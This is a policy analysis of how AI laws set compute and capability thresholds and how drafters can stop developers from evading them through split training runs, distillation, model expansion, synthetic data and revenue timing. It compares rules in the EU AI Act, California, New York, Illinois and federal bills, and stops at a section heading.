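# Designing anti-evasion rules for AI compute and capability thresholds

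## What AI thresholds measure and what counts as evading them

Some artificial intelligence laws apply only to the biggest models or developers. The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute built around one, and bills in the US Congress would add more. Each law sets a numerical threshold, and developers above it have duties that those below it do not, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents to a state agency or, in Illinois, hiring an outside auditor. The threshold also gives companies close to it a reason to stay below it, and some ways of doing so leave the model just as dangerous. Anti-evasion rules are the parts of a law that block those methods.

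A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A capability threshold is a level of ability, shown by testing, above which duties or prohibitions apply. Other thresholds measure a company's revenue, spending or market value. The American statutes use compute to pick out models and revenue to pick out companies. Capability matters at a later step. For instance, California's law requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and assess their models against them.

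### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the long calculation that sets them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step in the calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A developer that uses half as many chips for twice as long uses the same amount of training compute.

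For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, there is a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, which makes 2, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly twice as much, which makes another 4. So a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American one of 10^26. To reach the American figure, the same model would have to read about 42 trillion tokens. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for them the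 formula takes that smaller number.)

Hardware records allow a second estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours they ran, and the share of that speed they reached. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, mentions both methods, and a regulator can use them to check a developer's arithmetic against a data centre's logs. Outsiders usually lack the data for either method. Heim notes that developers used to publish their totals alongside their research but have largely stopped, so public figures for many leading models are estimates.

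### The thresholds as they stand

The 10^26 figure is still used in American AI legislation, although the first two measures that included it were revoked or vetoed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023 as a reporting threshold, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. California used the figure again in SB 53 a year after the veto, and New York and Illinois followed.

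| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Threshold on the model | Threshold on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | None |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
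| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, frameworks and audits due from January 2028 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in the House, under revision | More than 10^26 operations | Over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates. Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. Very large: revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |

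The state laws resemble each other because the later ones borrowed from the earlier ones. New York's amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer in almost the same words as California's SB 53 (AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original New York act defined a large developer by compute, and the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test. The Illinois figures come from Mondaq (2026), which also reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

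The two columns of thresholds trigger different duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a risk framework, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and file details of their ownership. A company therefore gains more by evading the compute threshold than the revenue threshold. Staying under the revenue threshold exempts it only from the additional duties, but keeping its models under the compute threshold exempts it from the whole law, whatever its revenue, because a developer with no frontier model cannot be a large frontier developer.

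The federal figures are the least settled. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute figure but defines its company tiers by revenue and AI spending together. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that each tier adds to the duties of the one below. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the June 2026 draft required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, which would have exempted a lab with billions in investment but no product. The July bill applies the $50 million test only to the large tier and above.

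Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, outlined a revision on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to start again.

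Other federal proposals set different thresholds. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would require government testing for developers above a compute threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act bases its threshold on company value instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval for its charter.

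The EU and American compute thresholds have different legal effects. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This presumption is rebuttable, so it holds unless the company proves otherwise. The American statutes define a model above 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model, and its developer cannot avoid that classification by showing that the model is harmless.

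### Why legislators use compute

Compute is attractive as a threshold because it rises with the things legislators worry about and is much easier to measure. Heim's case rests on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more compute are predictably more capable, and on several practical advantages. A developer can work out the total before training starts, so duties such as securing the weights can apply during the run. Cloud companies can see roughly how much compute a customer uses without looking at the customer's model. A run of 10^26 operations also costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. California's legislature seems to have found this persuasive, since SB 53 tells the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to prefer tests that a developer can apply in advance and that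 outsiders can verify.

Heim also argues that compute is hard to game. A developer can change a model's score on a particular benchmark without much changing its general capability, but for a given architecture and algorithm, training with less compute produces a weaker model. A developer who stays under the threshold to avoid the rule therefore gives up some of the capability that the threshold exists to catch. Better algorithms and distillation from a stronger model weaken this argument, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the later paper that Heim wrote with Leonie Koessler, accordingly calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it as an initial filter, followed by evaluations of the model.

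Legislators have provided ways to adjust thresholds as algorithms improve. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes every year, starting by January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is odd because the bill lists algorithmic efficiency as one reason for a change, and more efficient algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous.

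Even if algorithms did not improve, Heim's argument would apply only to developers who get under a threshold by using less training compute. Scaling laws give developers no reason to avoid the other method, which is to use just as much compute but arrange for less of it to count.

### Planning, avoidance and concealment

A developer that has planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but does not want to be a frontier developer under California law could cut the run to 9 × 10^25. The model would be somewhat weaker and the law would not apply. This is lawful planning rather than evasion. The legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a developer that actually trains a weaker model moves further behind the frontier. A rule that penalised this would in effect lower the threshold without a vote by the legislature.

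The developer could also keep all 1.2 × 10^26 operations and split them between two companies. One company does the first 6 × 10^25, a sister company continues training the same weights for another 6 × 10^25, and each counts only its own run. Every document is accurate and the model is as capable as planned. This is avoidance, which means following the words of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Whether it succeeds depends on how the rule is drafted. The California and New York laws both count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward the original run's total, but only if "the developer" makes those modifications, and who counts as the developer is open to argument when two companies are involved.

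A developer could also do the full training run and falsely tell the state that it used only 9 × 10^25 operations, which is concealment. The law already covers this model, so better definitions would not help. The regulator needs to know how much compute the developer actually used. Concealment therefore calls for records, inspections and penalties, whereas avoidance calls for better drafting. Tax lawyers make much the same distinction and reserve the word "evasion" for concealment, but a legislature that wants its threshold to work has to deal with both.

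Planning is harder to distinguish from avoidance than either is from lying. A workable test is whether the thing the number stands for fell along with the number. A developer that trains less and gets a weaker model passes this test, as does a company that reduces its revenue by selling a division. Sister companies that split a training run fail it, as does a company that moves a division to another company under the same owner. Distillation is harder to classify because the developer of the new model uses less compute but may still get close to the stronger model's abilities. Whether that counts as avoidance depends on whether the legislature cared about compute or abilities, and a statute that mentions only compute does not settle the question.

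### What developers can manipulate, and three kinds of test

A developer trying to stay below a threshold can work on the amount, the entity, the date or the asset.

The most obvious way to evade a threshold is to manipulate the amount it measures. Splitting one activity into parts so that each stays below a threshold is called structuring, a term from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. The usual defence is an aggregation rule, which adds together the amounts of several runs, transactions or companies before applying the threshold. Relabelling can also reduce the amount counted. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the American laws count integer operations as well. Heim advises Europe to adopt the broader term because training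 may not always use floating-point arithmetic. Otherwise, a developer that switched to integers could claim that most of its training compute doesn't count towards the threshold.

Changing the entity means putting the run, the revenue or the model into a different company, or a company in a different place. This is why the company thresholds include a company's affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. Relocating does little to avoid the state laws, which by Mondaq's reading apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. It matters more for taxes and export controls. A pending Senate bill, S. 4825, would tax AI companies by taking newly issued shares, according to PolicyRisk. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the bill includes rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad.

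Every company threshold has to be measured over some period, so the timing of revenue and transfers matters. California uses the preceding calendar year, so receiving revenue in January instead of December can delay a company's duties by a year. The FRONTIER Act would use the preceding 36 months and recalculate on the first of every month, so a company would gain much less by delaying revenue. A company can also complete a transfer just before a law takes effect.

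The asset is the model itself. A developer can make a derived model from an existing one by fine-tuning (training it further, often on narrower data), expansion (adding parameters), merging (combining the weights of several models) or distillation (training one model on another's outputs to get similar abilities with less compute). Each technique can produce something that the developer may present as a new and smaller model. A developer can also give another company an unchanged copy of the weights and keep its own. New York's duties fall on whoever trained the model, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law as leaving out companies that only use, license or host models that others developed.

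Older areas of law have long dealt with transfers like these, mostly with three kinds of test. A lookback period is a past period whose events or amounts count when a regulator applies the law. In an American bankruptcy, for example, the trustee can often recover payments that the debtor made to creditors in the 90 days before filing. The FRONTIER Act's 36 months is also a lookback period, but it is used to measure a company's size, not its transfers. A magnitude test covers a transfer or change because of its absolute or proportional size. For example, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares has to disclose it. A purpose test covers a transaction because one of its aims was to avoid the rule. Many tax treaties, for instance, refuse a tax benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement.

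Dates and sizes are definite, which makes them easy to prove but also easy to plan around. A company that knows about a 90-day window can wait until the 91st day. Purpose is much harder to plan around, but someone has to prove it, usually from emails and board papers that the company itself holds. The ban on structuring bank deposits uses a purpose test to distinguish deposits that look identical on paper. A shopkeeper can legally deposit $9,000 every Friday because that is the week's takings, but commits a crime by depositing $9,000 a week from $50,000 in cash to keep the bank from filing a report. Legislators can make purpose easier to prove with a rebuttable presumption, under which a transfer of a certain size or within a certain period counts as avoidance unless the company shows that it had another reason.

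## Deciding which training compute counts

A law that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations must also specify which operations count. Developers use compute for the main training run, further training afterwards, data generation, failed experiments, and earlier models used to build the new one. If the law excludes any of these, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to move compute into that category.

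*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that save training compute and proposes a rule for each. Its US proposals were amendments to Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, but they carry over to the state laws, which use the same 10^26 figure. The main principle of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is that a developer should count everything it puts into developing a model, except free open resources and work that only reduces risk.

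### The wording of the laws

The California and New York laws count the compute used for the original training run plus any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. (In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in July, has a nearly identical provision, with "substantial modification" in place of California's "material modifications".

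The bill's catch-all for "substantial modification" adds almost nothing if read literally. The bill defines the term elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, and these changes use little or no training compute. The definition also covers only models that are already frontier models, whereas compute is counted to find out whether a model is one. A developer that enlarged an old model and kept training it could argue that this was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning and so didn't count. A separate definition of "substantial modification" for counting compute would fix the problem.

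The EU's threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. A recital (an explanatory note at the front of the AI Act) extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) generally has to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

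The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models do not seem to have changed in 2026. The Danish version of their download page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), dates them 18 July 2025 and listed no newer version as of April 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives them two different 2026 dates, probably by mistake, but describes the same content, including the 10^23 FLOP threshold above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. But the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

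### The main run and the training after it

Pistillo and Villalobos identify no gap in the main run, but its compute total still depends on definitions. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The usual formula counts 6 operations per parameter per token, including 2 for reading the text. Repeating the reading step in full raises the count to 8, so a run of 9 × 10^25 operations by the formula would take 1.2 × 10^26 on the actual chips. The American laws have no rule on which figure to use.

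The Commission does not count recomputation, and neither does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Casper and colleagues criticise the Forum's guidelines for this, arguing that every exclusion gives developers somewhere to hide compute. The Commission has the better argument, and I think most engineers would agree, because recalculating a number doesn't train the model any further.

The estimation method also affects the total. The Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Heim and Jaime Sevilla compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the formula and the hardware records differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer close to the threshold can therefore report the lower estimate. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric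 mean, the square root of their product. If the formula gives 8 × 10^25 and the hardware records give 1.3 × 10^26, the mean is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model is over the American threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a fine-tuning loophole in which a developer trains a model to just below the threshold, then trains it further on general data and treats the second stage as a separate, smaller job. Biden's order had no rule against this. California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over 10^26.

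They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one run or cumulatively. The 15% comes from a scaling law. In the data they use, a model's test loss (its error in predicting text) varies by about 1% by chance, so they need an improvement of about 2% to be confident it is real. They assume loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. A 2% fall therefore needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

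The 15% floor is a reasonable estimate of when extra training makes a model better in general, but it is more likely to miss a dangerous improvement in one area. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Heim and colleagues describe a small model whose score on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. A developer could also game the floor by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adding 14%. The total would be about 1.03 × 10^26, but the model would officially count as 9 × 10^25. The state laws have no floor, which is better for a developer's own models because the developer knows how much compute it used and can easily add the figures.

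Casper and colleagues would also count later training from the first operation, but would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that a regulator could audit. Heim and colleagues advise against this because safety training often also makes a model more capable. In their worked example, Tülu 405B, a stage of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The exemption may not be worth arguing over, because leaving out so little training would rarely keep a model under a threshold, and developers could try to claim the exemption for larger amounts.

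### Data written by models, and runs that fail

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. Generating it can take far more compute than training on it. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned from games against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

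Pistillo and Villalobos do not treat synthetic data as a separate loophole. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to generate it as part of creating the dataset. The European Commission also counts this compute, even for samples the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The American laws don't mention data generation, and a developer could argue that it happens before the "original training run" begins.

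However, the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from the rest of the internet. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to generate a dataset, publish it, and then train on it without counting that compute. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. The Commission could add the same exception to its guidelines without amending the AI Act.

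Developers can also replace synthetic data with text written by people, which costs a lot of money but uses no compute. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the rules. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that exceeded both, so a developer could have avoided it by staying under either one.

Deciding whether to count discarded runs is harder. Developers run many experiments and sometimes train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute from all of these runs, while Heim and colleagues would count only the final run. The Commission leaves out experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned from them. Pistillo and Villalobos don't discuss the question.

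Suppose a developer trains five versions at 3 × 10^25 each and releases one. Under Casper and colleagues' principle, the total is 1.5 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, although the released model is probably only a little better than any single run of 3 × 10^25. Counting all five runs seems too strict if the threshold is meant to stand for capability. But if discarded runs don't count, a developer could hide compute by calling a run "failed" and later using its weights or outputs. A narrower rule would count a discarded run whenever any of its weights or outputs went into the final model, and require the developer to list the other large runs so that a regulator could check that they weren't used.

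### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from another model (the teacher). Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways developers could use distillation to evade a threshold. A teacher below the threshold may produce a student as capable as a larger model that the law would have covered. Or a developer may train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a capable student that is below the threshold. They expect the second route to depend heavily on how well regulators check for unreleased models. They suggest two rules. One would cover any student whose teacher was over the threshold. The other would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten. For these models, the American threshold would become 10^25 and the European one 10^24.

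The evidence that distillation reduces compute tenfold is thin. Several of the examples offered compare the student's size with the teacher's without showing that the two perform equally well. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In the examples that compare models with equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Lowering the threshold tenfold for all distilled models would therefore catch many weak ones. Basing a student's status on its teacher's avoids having to estimate the reduction, but it doesn't help when the teacher is below the threshold.

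Casper and colleagues reach a similar result by counting the teacher's training as part of the student's development. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a direct cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, and the figure did not include the cost of training R1.

The Commission chose the opposite rule in its guidelines, which expressly exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. A provider still has to count the compute used to generate unpublished training data with the parent model, but this is usually much smaller. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a parent model with a trillion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^24 operations to generate 2 trillion tokens. Training that model might have taken a hundred times as many.

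Another paragraph of the same guidelines supports the opposite reading. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. A student distilled from the provider's own teacher might therefore legally count as the same model as the teacher, and all of the teacher's compute would be included in its total. The Commission should settle which reading applies, because the two can give totals that differ by a factor of ten or more.

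If a company trains a student model on outputs bought from another developer's teacher model, Casper and colleagues' principles would have it count the compute used to produce those outputs, estimated from the price if necessary, but apparently not the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos's first rule would cover the student regardless of who owned the teacher. That tracks capability better, but it could reach very small groups. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six built Orca, a model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4.

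### Reusing and enlarging older models

A developer can stay under the 10^26 threshold by adding parameters to a model that is already trained. The original run and the expansion may each fall below the threshold but exceed it together. Or expansion may be efficient enough to keep the total below the threshold, even though the model is as good as one that took more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos collect estimates that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of compute, and propose a threshold of 5 × 10^25 for expanded models in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

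Adding the compute from the two runs together solves the first problem but not the second, which is that expansion makes training more efficient. In one cited experiment, the small starting model used only 1% of the total compute, yet starting from it cut the compute needed for the larger model by about half. Very little of that saving came from the earlier compute; the rest came from a better training method. Legislators don't set separate thresholds for other improvements in training methods, and it isn't obvious why expansion should have one. Most of the experiments also used models trained with far less than 10^26 operations. It makes more sense to account for efficiency gains by updating the general threshold.

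Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train an older model if the developer trained or paid for that model, but not if it downloaded the model for free from someone else. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind any existing weights that a provider builds into a new model, including by merging models. Heim and colleagues are more lenient when a developer combines models into a mixture of experts, which is a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. For a combination of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would count 10^25 rather than 10^26, because combining the models adds less capability than the total compute suggests. They concede that developers could exploit this. Under a threshold of 10^26, a developer could combine ten models of 9 × 10^25 and report only 9 × 10^25. Adding up the compute, as the Commission does, may overstate the combined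 model's capability, but it gives developers no reason to split training across several models.

### Compute spent when the model is used

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each request, for instance by reasoning at length or by trying many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that none of the laws they studied counts this extra compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

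One proposal would convert any compute a model uses beyond the normal amount per request into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If the developer ran it at 10^14 per request, the law would treat it as a model trained with 10^26 operations.

Converting compute per request into training compute and adding it to a model's total is the least workable of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals. Training compute is a property of the model, but compute per request depends on the user, and anyone who has the weights can raise it after release. The conversion rate also varies by task, so one model would have several totals. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of smaller models that could benefit from extra compute per request, and that the cost of each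 request may deter developers from relying on it. Casper and colleagues define development as preparing data, training, building the surrounding software and testing, which leaves out compute spent serving customers. Drafters worried about this gap would do better to have models tested with a generous compute budget.

### Two models under five counting rules

Suppose one developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Another trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26, keeps it private, and distils it into a student model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The table applies each method of counting to the American threshold of 10^26.

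| Counting rule | Base model plus later training | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 8 × 10^25, not covered | 2 × 10^25, not covered |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 2 × 10^25, not covered |
| European Commission's exclusion of parent models | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 2 × 10^25 plus the teacher's writing, probably not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.1 × 10^26, covered because the later training is 37.5% of the first run | Covered because the teacher is |
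| Casper and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 3.2 × 10^26, covered |

All the rules except the first deal with the base model. Only the rules that track what a model was made from cover the student model.

The second developer would still have duties, assuming the regulator knew about the private teacher. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to, and the teacher is a frontier model. But the student would not be, so releasing it would not trigger the duties that come with releasing a frontier model. In Europe, the example would need a smaller student of, say, 8 × 10^24, because a student of 2 × 10^25 is over the European threshold by itself.

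### Companies that adapt other developers' models

A rule that counts the original model's compute toward models derived from it can cover companies that do little training themselves. For example, a start-up might download an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it on medical records using 10^22, which is 0.005% of the original compute. If the law adds the two figures, the start-up's model is over 10^26. Under the California and New York wording, one could argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new version. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as exempting companies that only use, license or host a model, but fine-tuning goes beyond those activities.

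This could affect many developers. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A regulator could usually learn more about the original model from its own developer than from the developers who modified it.

The 15% floor is much more useful here than it is for a developer's own models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 run costs $100 million, so the floor would affect only companies that spend more than $15 million on a modification. Casper and colleagues instead protect small developers by not counting free open models at all. The start-up would count only its own 10^22 operations. A large company that added 9 × 10^25 operations to the same open model would also count only what it added, even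 though its model would contain 2.9 × 10^26 operations of training. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want a special rule for open models that are already over a threshold.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models that were already over 10^25 FLOP and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* explained that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not face all the obligations for a small change.

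The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed amount would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. SB 1047 did use a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, together with a cost of more than $10 million. For the open model of 2 × 10^26 operations, this equals the 15% floor, while the Commission's third is 6.7 × 10^25. The third becomes very large as models grow. A company could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify a model of 3 × 10^26 without becoming a provider in Europe, although that is nearly enough compute to train from scratch what American law counts as a frontier model.

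The rule also leaves a gap just under the European threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which is over the threshold of 10^25. But the first company's model was below the threshold, and the second company isn't a provider because its modification used only 28% as much compute as the original. Nobody therefore has to assess the modified model for systemic risk unless the Commission designates it individually. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The guidelines also don't state how to treat several modifications of 30% each, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos would add them together.

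A drafter could keep the Commission's approach and close most of this gap with two changes. First, the law would add up successive modifications by the same company and its affiliates, and make the company responsible once they reached a third of the original compute or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whichever was lower. Second, it would make the company responsible if its modification took the total over the threshold and used more than a few percent of the original compute. The start-up's 10^22 FLOP would still be far below all these limits.

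### Keeping the number up to date

Even a perfect count of training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take 5 × 10^25 a year later and 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. A model that legislators meant to cover would then be well below the threshold, even though its developer had done nothing to evade the law.

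Companies keep buying more chips, so more models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). For the end of 2026, they forecast 24 models above 10^26 (12 to 38). Mondaq's count of a handful this year suggests that the forecast is too high, but developers publish too few compute totals to be sure.

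Given these trends, the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of capability, but rise if the aim is to watch the most advanced models with a limited staff. Heim and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year, and concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review the compute threshold at least every two years, but the official could only raise it. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill requires the official to choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations came to present such a risk, the official could not lower the threshold to include it, and Congress would have to pass another law. The bill also does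 not address distillation, so each increase would let a larger number of capable distilled models fall below the threshold.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) starts its threshold at 10^25 operations. Each year, the Treasury and the Commerce Department would adjust it to stay equivalent to 10^25 operations at the time the law passed. If compute needs halved every year, the threshold would fall to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. This would be a heavy burden in a law that applied to every developer, but the bill taxes only companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, so small developers would be exempt regardless of the threshold.

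Equivalence is difficult to measure. The bill does not specify a test, and training efficiency has improved more for some tasks than for others. Heim and colleagues warn that experiments to measure the improvement are prohibitively expensive, and suggest that regulators might have to fund some themselves. Without an agreed method, companies would have good grounds to dispute the new figure each year.

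A third option is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a steady number would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But the yearly ranges are wide, from about 6 to 35 models, and when Kumar and Manning tested the method on past years, its median estimate for 2021 was 9 models, while the actual number was 19.

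A relative threshold also lets one company's decisions change another's duties. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is covered. When someone trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and the smaller model is no longer covered, although it is no safer than before. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Publishing the threshold at fixed intervals would help developers plan, and keeping models covered once they have crossed it would prevent a rival's larger run from exempting them.

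## Writing capability thresholds that are hard to avoid

A law could apply to any model that can, say, guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It would then cover a model distilled from a larger one, as well as a small model that reaches this capability by using a lot of compute on each request. Developers would gain nothing by splitting a training run or leaving the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total.

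Capability thresholds are hard to make evasion-proof because the developer is usually the one who tests what the model can do. The same model can come out above or below a threshold depending on which version the developer tests, what tools the model gets, how hard the testers try, and when they test it.

### Who sets the threshold, and against what baseline

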